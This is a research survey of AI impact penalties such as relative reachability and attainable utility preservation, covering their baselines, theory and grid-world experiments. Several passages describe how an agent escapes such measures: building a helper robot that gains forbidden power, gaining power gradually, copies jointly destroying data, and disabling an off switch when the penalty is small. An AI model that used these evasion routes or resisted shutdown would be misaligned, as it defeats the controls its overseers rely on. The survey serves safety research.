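The inaction baseline has a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a belt is carrying a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for every moment that the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

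*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, because the baseline includes the intact vase from then on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline, partly because it gives an agent no penalty for doing nothing.

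A comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies when the agent acts.

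Even this remedy misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future includes the breakage. Once it is outside, it gets no reward for closing the door, because the vase would now break by default. The paper recommends an inaction baseline that runs from the beginning because it does reward closing the door, a kind of offsetting that this task needs even though offsetting spoils the rescue.

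Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about where good outcomes come from. The starting state makes sense as a baseline if people have already arranged the world to suit them. Inaction from the beginning makes sense if the world would have developed well without the agent. The stepwise version makes sense if people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

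*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline without any agent to define harm, not to train an agent. An agent is detrimental if people would have been better off if nobody had deployed it. Even a robot that breaks a vase meets that condition, so to separate catastrophes from minor harm, the paper adds a much lower reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. It measures a catastrophe by how far the value of an agent's results falls from the baseline towards that point. This requires estimating how much people value each outcome, which impact measures try to avoid.

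### Counting the states that remain within reach

Earlier work on safe exploration penalised an agent if it could no longer return to the baseline state. Every irreversible action received the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break ninety-nine more without further penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at every state the agent might want to reach, not just one. The reachability of state y from state x is

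R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If b is the baseline state, c the current state and n the number of possible states, the deviation is

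d = (1/n) × the sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0).

The formula measures how much harder each state has become to reach, counts any state that has become easier to reach as zero, and averages the results.

In a room of vases that the agent can break but not mend, with γ set to 1 so that delays add no penalty, half of all states have any given vase intact. Breaking one vase makes those states unreachable, for a score of 0.5. Breaking a second puts three quarters of all states out of reach and raises the score to 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. The kinetic energies of two moving robot arms add up, but under this measure the harm from ten broken vases is less than twice the harm from one.

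Relative reachability also requires a lot of computation, because it compares every state with every other. A disk with 40 files, each either present or deleted, has about a trillion possible states and so about 10²⁴ pairs to compare.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the one for the task. These measure what the agent could still do if somebody gave it a different job, but the agent does not try to earn the auxiliary rewards.

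For each auxiliary goal i, the method uses a quantity called a Q-value. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary, and doubling them all would double the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scale. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, this can be the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

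SCALE(s) = the sum over all i of Q_i(s, ∅).

The full reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the task. An action that reduces every auxiliary goal to zero has a penalty equal to the scale, so it costs exactly λ. The weight is therefore the price of losing the ability to do anything else. Turner and colleagues say that it can loosely express how far the designer suspects the task reward is wrong.

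In the disk-cleaning example, the agent earns one point for each gigabyte it frees. It can delete either half a gigabyte of temporary files or a one-gigabyte archive with the only copy of last year's accounts. The designer has given it three auxiliary goals.

| | Wait | Delete temporary files | Delete accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen recent web pages | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Answer questions about the accounts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
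| Find a file by name | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.7 | 8 |
| Penalty divided by scale of 20 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.4 |
| Reward for freed space | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total with λ = 2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.2 |

Deleting the temporary files makes web pages a little slower to reopen and other files a little easier to find. Both changes add slightly to the penalty. Deleting the accounts makes one goal impossible to achieve, so the agent prefers to delete the temporary files, even though this frees only half as much space.

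The agent's choice depends on λ. Below about 1.4 the agent deletes the accounts, and above about 14.3 it does nothing. The choice also depends on the reward. If the archive held two gigabytes, deleting it would score 1.2 and the agent would delete it even with λ at 2.

AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to deter it from disabling its off switch. Suppose the designers are about to shut an agent down. In the baseline, where it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would raise its abilities far above the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, but AUP's penalty is large, provided the simulation runs past the moment of shutdown. Comparing outcomes only one step ahead gives too small a penalty, because an agent that waits one step may still have time to disable the switch on the next.

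AUP is roughly the same as relative reachability when it has one auxiliary goal for each state and penalizes only losses. Its practical advantage is that the designer can use a few goals instead of comparing every pair of states.

### A reward for being ready for the next task

Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure in 2020 from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can no longer put flowers in it. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they add a bonus for being able to carry out a future task:

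bonus = β × D × the sum over all tasks i of F(i) × V_i.

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it has not. The weight β sets how much future tasks count, and the researchers choose the highest β at which the agent still finishes its current task.

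On its own, the bonus encourages interference. If a person is about to eat some food, future tasks that involve the food will become impossible, and the agent can keep its bonus by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents pursue the same goal, and the bonus depends on whichever reaches it later. If the person has eaten the food in the reference agent's world, the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible result. In that case, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

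Under this formula, an irreversible action scores much worse than one that only causes a delay. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose the reference agent needs three steps to reach a goal. If the real agent has moved a chair into its own path and needs five steps, its value for that goal falls from 0.970 to 0.951. If it has destroyed something the goal requires, the value falls to zero, a loss about fifty times as large. AUP and relative reachability behave similarly, because a change the agent can undo only delays it, while one it cannot undo permanently rules out some goals. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) cite relative reachability as a precedent for a scheme that sorts agents' tool calls into five classes according to how far someone can undo them.

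These measures can also distinguish between actions that no physical quantity could, such as deleting a small customer table and deleting a huge one. AUP assigns a higher penalty to deleting the huge table if more auxiliary goals depend on it.

### Versions for other kinds of agent

An office assistant built on a language model has no table of Q-values, and it rarely knows the full state of the systems it works with. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to incomplete information by comparing what the agent believes before and after an action. If one auxiliary goal is that the off switch should work, and the agent's confidence that it does falls from 99 to 60 per cent, the change for that goal is 0.39. Nayebi makes low impact the fourth of five ranked aims, behind deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. The task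 reward comes last. It has a maximum, and the weights are far enough apart that it can never outweigh the aims above it, which makes the impact penalty more like a cap.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models or programs that check for risky code. Each overseer scores both the action and a cautious default, and the action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores across all overseers. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

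Overman and Bayati also adjust λ while the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the tolerated average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a harmful outcome counts as a loss of 1, a harmless one as 0, and the designer tolerates one harmful outcome in twenty. With η at 1, each harmful outcome raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so the two balance at the tolerated rate. The rule learns from harm that has already happened, which makes it unsuitable for an accident that must not happen even once.

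### Why random goals might protect the right one

In the disk example, the designer had to think of the accounts to include a goal about them. AUP would be much more like an energy limit if it worked without such a goal. Turner and colleagues argue that this may be possible, because even randomly generated goals can lead an agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents this as a hope rather than a proven result.

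The argument is that different goals depend on many of the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and breaking a machine makes it harder to produce anything that machine could have made. If an action makes the correct goal harder to achieve, it will probably do the same to many other goals, some of which are likely to be in the auxiliary set.

A simplified disk shows why a few random goals might be enough. Suppose the agent can change anything on it, except that it cannot restore the accounts once it has deleted them. Half of all possible states include the accounts. A random goal gives every state an arbitrary value, so there is an even chance that its best state includes the accounts, in which case deleting them would put that state out of reach. With five random goals, the chance that every goal's best state stays within reach after the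 deletion is 1 in 32. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in one of their small test environments, and take this as a sign that the values of different goals are correlated.

But the same calculation applies to any file the agent can't restore. Random goals protect a worthless log file as strongly as the accounts, because deleting either one rules out half of the possible states. The designer doesn't have to list harms, but the agent may become too cautious to clean the disk at all. Turner and colleagues suggest that in more complicated settings, a few goals related to the agent's work would serve better. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and make products could use those skills as its auxiliary goals in a new job. Choosing such goals again requires some of the designer's judgment about what matters, though a single goal about vases covers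 every way of breaking one.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave the idea a firmer basis. They consider an agent that does not yet know its true goal and has a probability p of learning it at each step. They compare it to a taxi driver who waits where many likely customers would be easy to pick up. Until the agent learns the goal, its best policy is to maximise

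(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average reward attainable from here,

with somewhat more weight on the near future than it would otherwise give. Both averages are over all the goals the designer might have in mind. If p is zero, the agent should simply act on its best guess. As p rises, it becomes more important to be ready for whatever the goal turns out to be.

This result only partly supports AUP. It protects the true goal on average over the goals the designer considers possible, and random goals may represent those goals poorly. It also rewards the agent for gaining abilities, which AUP penalises. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it.

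Measuring an agent's own options can also miss a loss of options for people. An agent that locks everyone else out of a database may still be able to pursue all its own auxiliary goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead starts from how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals, and adds this up over people and over time. The agent does not need to know which goals people actually have, but it needs a model of how they would pursue each possible goal.

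Like the energy limit, AUP with random goals does not require the designer to know in advance what might go wrong. But its penalty is much harder to check from outside than a robot's mass and speed, because it depends on Q-values. These are predictions of what the agent could achieve in the future, and in Turner and colleagues' method the agent learns them itself.

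## Theory: why the measures do not give an upper bound on harm

An energy limit protects people in two steps. The controller keeps the robot's energy below a threshold, and below that threshold a blunt arm cannot hurt anyone badly. An impact penalty would likewise have to keep the agent's impact score low, and a low score would have to mean little harm. Critics have found gaps in both steps, and some of the most serious objections come from people who have designed impact measures.

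### A penalty sets a price

In the disk-cleaning example, the agent spared last year's accounts when deleting them earned one point, but deleted them when it earned two. Raising λ from 2 to 5 would protect them again. But any λ above 14.3 stops the agent from working, because deleting the temporary files earns only 14.3 points per unit of impact. Deleting the accounts has an impact of 0.4, so it exceeds that rate if it earns more than 5.7 points. Any λ high enough to protect the accounts would then also stop the agent from deleting the temporary files. A hard cap on impact at 0.1 would block the deletion of the accounts however much it earned.

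Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the task reward by some number leaves the agent's best policy unchanged only if the designer multiplies λ, the weight on the penalty, by the same number. Doubling the reward alone therefore weakens the penalty's effect as much as halving λ would.

Setting λ high can stop the agent from finishing its task. In most of Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, the agent earned one point for reaching a goal, and reaching it ended the episode. The agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and finishing was worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Few office tasks rule out everything else once done, so their threshold would be different, but the designer would still need to know how much impact the task requires before choosing λ.

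Another reply is to rank the goals instead of trading them off through a penalty. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a study of neural networks that learn to care for others, the agent first excludes actions that would do unacceptable harm to the people affected, then chooses among the rest by its own objective. The paper contrasts this with AUP, which makes protection part of the reward, and with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. When the constraint comes first, no amount of reward can justify breaking it, but the agent still needs a reliable way to tell which actions are harmful.

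Overman and Bayati adjust the penalty weight λ over time, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after each harmless one. They prove that the long-run average loss is at or below the designer's target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. The proof requires a default action that is safe enough to fall back on, and someone has to observe the loss after each action. Each loss is capped at 1, so with a target of one in twenty, an agent could cause fifty harmful outcomes in a thousand actions and stay within the guarantee, whether each outcome was a misplaced file or a destroyed company. λ also multiplies the difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for the default, so no value of λ can deter a harmful action that every overseer scores the same as the default.

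### When doing nothing is dangerous

Most impact measures treat doing nothing as zero impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so steering round a bend counts as an enormous impact because the car would otherwise crash. A baseline of inaction from the beginning has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

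Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which an expert might have to write by hand for each kind of task. Writing one takes time and is not always feasible. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had instead treated the baseline as what happens by default, which does not have to be safe. They reasoned that if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent did not cause it, so it is not a side effect.

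That is a reasonable account of what an agent is responsible for, but it cannot provide an upper bound on harm. An agent that lets the car crash has an impact of zero, whereas a robot arm with zero kinetic energy cannot strike anyone. With office software, too, stopping can often do harm. If an agent stops halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, both the old and new copies may be unusable.

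### Which effects to undo

The baseline also affects what an agent does after it finishes its task. If the baseline is inaction from the beginning, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back. The stepwise baseline removes that reason, but it also removes the agent's reason to close a door it opened on its way out.

Lindner and colleagues explain why one baseline fails in the vase example and the other fails in the door example. An unbroken vase is a consequence of the task, and probably the reason somebody assigned it, so the agent should preserve that result. The agent should close the door again, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. A formula that measures distance from a baseline can't distinguish these two kinds of effect.

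Krakovna and colleagues suggested letting the agent undo anything, but continuing to reward it for as long as the task stays completed. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore other damage. Some tasks, such as keeping a server running, never reach a state that counts as finished. And an agent that keeps earning reward after completing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

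Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could reverse its effects, except those that follow from reaching its goal. Somebody has to draw the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

### Surroundings that magnify every action

In a chaotic environment, even a small movement leads to a future very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between typical actions, such as moving around, and unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A large penalty for firing a weapon barely interferes with ordinary work. But if movement itself has large effects, the agent either stands still or needs a penalty weight λ so low that the penalty no longer deters serious harm.

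Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track only coarse features of the world reduces this problem but does not remove it, because small disturbances can still change coarse features such as the weather. An advanced system might also do its job better by changing how it represents the world, and then the designer would no longer control how coarse the features are.

Comparing probabilities, which Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed, works better in principle. But in 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this approach. The approach also limits only the harm that the agent can foresee, unlike a cap on a robot's energy.

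### Harm that comes later

A comparison over a single step can miss a lot, as the off-switch example shows. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent remains on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points.

If the agent disables the switch immediately, its value for the auxiliary goal is 250. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so waiting is worth 0.996 × 250 = 249. The difference is 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, and a scale of 249, the agent loses less than 0.003 points for disabling its off switch. It can then earn a full point for reaching its goal.

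The penalty becomes large again if we simulate several more steps in which the agent does nothing. But the simulation has to end at some point, and the penalty doesn't include any harm that comes later. A longer simulation includes more delayed harm, but it also allows more time for the effects of harmless actions to grow chaotically.

The simulation can also misjudge actions that need a second step. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping robot. If the simulation assumes that the robot does nothing after taking off, the simulated robot never prepares to land, and a safe jump looks like a fall. They recommend simulating something closer to what the agent would do, such as its current policy.

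### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed one of the early impact measures with Levinstein, later described a way around most such measures. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), a robot earns a reward when it or another robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The corridor has teleporters along it, and any robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on, which represents gaining great power. To prevent this, the designer adds an auxiliary goal of pressing a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

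The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would make the auxiliary goal easier to achieve and moving away would make it harder, and AUP penalises both. If λ is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far the penalty works as intended.

Now suppose the robot can build a helper robot from nearby parts. While it builds the helper, it stays two moves from a teleporter. Its fastest way to the red button is still to go there itself, so its measured ability does not change and it incurs no penalty. After starting the helper, the first robot does nothing more, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks to the teleporter, gains the power the designer wanted to prevent, and presses the blue button.

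Simulating the future doesn't reliably solve the problem, as Armstrong explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's measured abilities as long as the robot behaves as the simulation assumes, and to act without this restriction otherwise. The penalty is then calculated from a simulated future in which the helper is harmless, even though the robot can release the real helper by behaving differently.

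This trick fails if the simulation assumes that the robot does nothing, because the robot also does nothing in reality. The helper then has to obey some limits, but they are weaker than the original ones. It only has to avoid pressing the red button, while AUP was supposed to keep the robot from becoming able to press it.

Adding the helper's abilities to the robot's score would require defining a helper. Armstrong asks what the formula should do if the robot sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve with a different goal, and a very simple helper may be no different from a boulder. To avoid the penalty, the robot does have to give up some control over the helper, because the abilities of a helper that obeyed every order would count as the robot's own.

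Measures that penalise only losses are more resistant to helpers. Suppose there is only one pair of legs and the robot gives them to an independent helper. The robot can no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on lost abilities applies. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit power, much more than they undermine relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

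Even without helpers, an agent can lower its score by restricting itself in ways that don't hinder its plan, because these measures are based on what the agent could do. For example, a robot that locked its own steering could walk straight past a teleporter without increasing its measured ability to use one.

In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Turner called this the main open problem in measuring impact. Turner then proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalising the agent for becoming better able to perform it. A paperclip-making agent could make ten paperclips a day, but would be penalised for acquiring factories that could make millions. To conceal this new ability, a helper would have to hold the agent back from its own task.

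Krakovna objected that this would abandon the attempt to prevent side effects. Suppose an AI system earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. The new penalty would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks. But it would not discourage the system from letting a virus escape, which might kill most people without making the system any better at designing viruses.

Armstrong also found a way around the new version. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and to start work immediately if it is finished a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected result, so the agent gets no penalty for continuing to build. Turner accepted that the problem had survived several improvements, but thought a better design might still solve it.

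A reader of Armstrong's longer post considered removing the comparison with inaction. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, since the formula treats a person and a helper the same way. The same reader compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase, which depends on his age, among other things. On this view, a reliable measure would need detailed rules for each environment. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was the wrong concept.

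### Many small steps and many copies

A robot's kinetic energy depends on its mass and current speed, however it reached that speed. The total AUP penalty can depend on how an agent gains power, and can be lower if the agent does so gradually. Suppose one action makes an agent ten times better at every auxiliary goal. Compared with doing nothing, the change is nine times the scale, so the penalty is 9λ. If the agent instead improves by 10 per cent at a time, it needs about 24 steps. The penalty for each step is only 0.1λ, because the scale grows with the agent's abilities, so the total is about 2.4λ.

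The measures can also miss harm that copies of an agent cause together. Suppose a company stores the same accounts on two disks, and a different agent cleans each disk. Each agent predicts that the other disk will stay intact, so deleting the accounts from its own disk would not affect its ability to answer questions about them. Each deletion has a measured impact of zero, but together they destroy the accounts. By contrast, the energies of two robot arms add up even if the arms are controlled independently.

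Treating all the agents as one and predicting their combined effect could avoid the second problem. But this would require knowing every agent that might act, including any that the agents create.

### One risk allowance for a tree of agents

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a quantity that does add up across copies. It considers agents that create other agents, which may create more. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a website might create several agents to diagnose the fault and others to draft repairs. Most work in a sandbox and cannot change the live site. Eventually one asks for permission to install its repair.

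In Wang's system, creating an agent inside the sandbox does not reduce the risk allowance. The whole tree of agents shares a single allowance, δ, which is the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Whenever an agent requests an action that could cause one, a program outside the agents estimates an upper limit on the probability that it will. The program subtracts this figure from the allowance before permitting the action, and blocks the action if too little remains. If the allowance is 5 per cent and the program subtracts 1 per cent for each action, the tree can take five such actions, whether it contains ten agents or ten thousand. If an agent repeats an action that has already gone ahead, the program subtracts the figure again.

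The theorem states that the probability of any catastrophe in the whole tree is at most δ. It relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. The agents don't have to fail independently, and the tree can grow in any way in response to what the agents find. An agent may pass part of its allowance to the agents it creates, provided that the total it uses and passes on never exceeds what it had.

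The theorem requires each risk estimate to hold even after taking into account how the request was chosen. Suppose half of all proposed repairs are harmless and the other half each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An estimate of 1 per cent per repair is correct on average. But if the parent agent tends to pick the ambitious repairs, and those are the dangerous ones, five repairs use up an allowance of 5 per cent while their actual risks can add up to 10 per cent. The proof also assumes that the sandbox prevents the catastrophe, that nobody has compromised the program that grants permission, and that the definition of a catastrophe covers the harms that matter.

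Wang also calculates the risk without a shared allowance. In this model, each agent with permission to act has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and failures are independent. If each such agent creates an average of 0.6 others with the same permission, the overall risk of catastrophe is 1.2 per cent. At an average of 1, it is 9.7 per cent, and at 1.4 it is 51.9 per cent. In the last case, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the overall risk only to 51.1 per cent, because there is a good chance that agents will keep creating more agents forever, with unlimited opportunities for one to fail.

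These figures come from a mathematical model and don't measure the failure rates of real agents, but they show why the number of agents with authority matters more than the number that exist. A tree in which each authorised agent creates three candidates stays below the threshold as long as fewer than one in three receives authority.

Wang's allowance works much like a robot's energy tank, except that the system deducts probabilities instead of joules. A robot's controller can calculate joules from forces and speeds, but the paper does not show how to estimate the probabilities reliably, and a score from a trained monitor would not be enough by itself. The allowance also limits the chance of a catastrophe, not its size, so whoever defines "catastrophe" has to decide how much harm is too much.

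### Whether a measure can ignore values

Impact measures were meant to work without a list of everything people care about, but the example of the chemical plant suggests that they may need one. Lindner and colleagues add that if the plant's AI system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so, because the penalty doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

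AUP can account for values through the choice of auxiliary goals. If one of the goals depends on clean water, AUP penalizes releasing poison. But as Lindner and colleagues point out, the designer then has to choose goals that cover everything important in every situation, which is close to the original problem. Turner replies that the most serious catastrophes require an agent to gain power, so limiting power might prevent them without any knowledge of human values. Krakovna's virus is a counterexample if a system can release it without first gaining power.

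*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, and measures how many bits of information such an objective contains about what its designer really wants. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an objective would need an impractically large number of these bits to be safe for a sufficiently capable agent to pursue.

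The main condition is that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people, while an agent acting without knowledge does little damage. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it, and few such arrangements would suit people. Similarly, an agent that manages a power grid's software is unlikely to get even one change accepted if it acts at random, so it needs considerable skill to cause a disaster.

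An impact penalty that depends only on outcomes is part of such an objective, so adding one doesn't avoid the result. AUP compares each action with inaction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Marklund and colleagues conclude that an agent with such a fixed objective can avoid catastrophe only if something limits its capabilities, and they prove that the right limit also lets it produce valuable results. This is an argument for restricting what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its objective.

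The robot limit also depends on knowing what matters. Engineers needed pain thresholds for each region of the body, and separate figures for sharp tools. Human bodies are similar enough that a few dozen measurements can serve every factory, but companies differ in which files they must not lose, so one company's list is of little use to another.

### Low impact as one of several aims

Even if an impact penalty isn't enough by itself, it might still help as part of a larger design. Nayebi uses AUP in an agent designed to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five aims, just above doing its task.

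Nayebi addresses the objection that a large enough task reward can outweigh any impact penalty. Let B be the largest value the task can have, and c the smallest penalty that has to be decisive. Nayebi requires the weight on low impact to be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, so that no task reward can outweigh a penalty of c or more. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, the ratio has to exceed 200. The agent can still be useful because its highest priority is to propose an action and wait for approval, which lets a person decide whether the action is worth its effects.

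Nayebi proves that this works exactly over a single round, and gives a second theorem for agents that act over many steps, make small errors and create other agents. The second theorem is much weaker than it first appears, because it requires the safety margin for low impact to exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin can't exceed the weight on low impact, which is less than a quarter of M because M also includes three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also grows with the number of steps. When γ is 0.1, it grows about tenfold per step and is soon too large to guarantee anything.

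To deal with helpers, Nayebi requires every agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five aims. This would rule out Armstrong's unrestricted helper, provided that it counts as an agent under the rule and nobody alters its aims afterwards. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety rules. Such a program could also be used to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop running, by building an agent that does something forbidden if and only if that program stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine this in every case.

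Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so an inspector could still certify an agent for a limited period. The measurements behind the five aims would also have to be accurate. Nayebi reports that the methods for estimating truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes), but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data.

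## Experiments with impact penalties

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, in five grid worlds with a few dozen states each. Each grid had one side effect for the agent to avoid. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could move one square or do nothing. It earned a point for reaching a goal square in four of the grids and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. The reward did not depend on whether the side effect occurred.

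In the grid called Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, from which the agent can never retrieve it. In Damage, a person paces across the route, and the agent could bump into them. In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. It can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is an unfinished task. In Offset, the agent should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

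The researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, none related to crates, people or switches. In Options, about five such goals were enough. The agent practised for 6,000 episodes, moving at random in the first 4,000 to learn how well it could achieve each goal.

Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time and compared the results with relative reachability, which counts the states an agent can still reach:

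| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, comparing one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the beginning as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
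| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures match the theory. The agent stopped the pallet when its baseline was the starting state, put the vase back on the belt when its baseline was inaction from the beginning, and disabled its off switch when the penalty covered only losses of ability.

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains. The comparison therefore supports those two choices more than replacing a list of states with a list of goals.

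The one-step version of AUP is model-free, so the agent learns from experience without a model that predicts the results of its actions. The agent disabled the off switch because the penalty one step ahead was tiny. It stopped doing so only when λ, the weight on the penalty, was above 1, and at those weights it could not reach any goal square. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid, and no agent has such a model of a company's computer systems.

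### A larger game

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, a game called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes AUP as a promising approach that needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Even simple patterns can develop chaotically. The agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells beside it, and earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Some grids also contain green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent.

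*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The game has billions of possible states, too many for an agent to learn about a goal that gives each one an unrelated random value. The researchers instead had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, collected what it saw, and trained a neural network to compress each view into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward without choosing what it should represent. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. In the last 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the penalty in place, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

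The results below compare this agent with one that learned by the same method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
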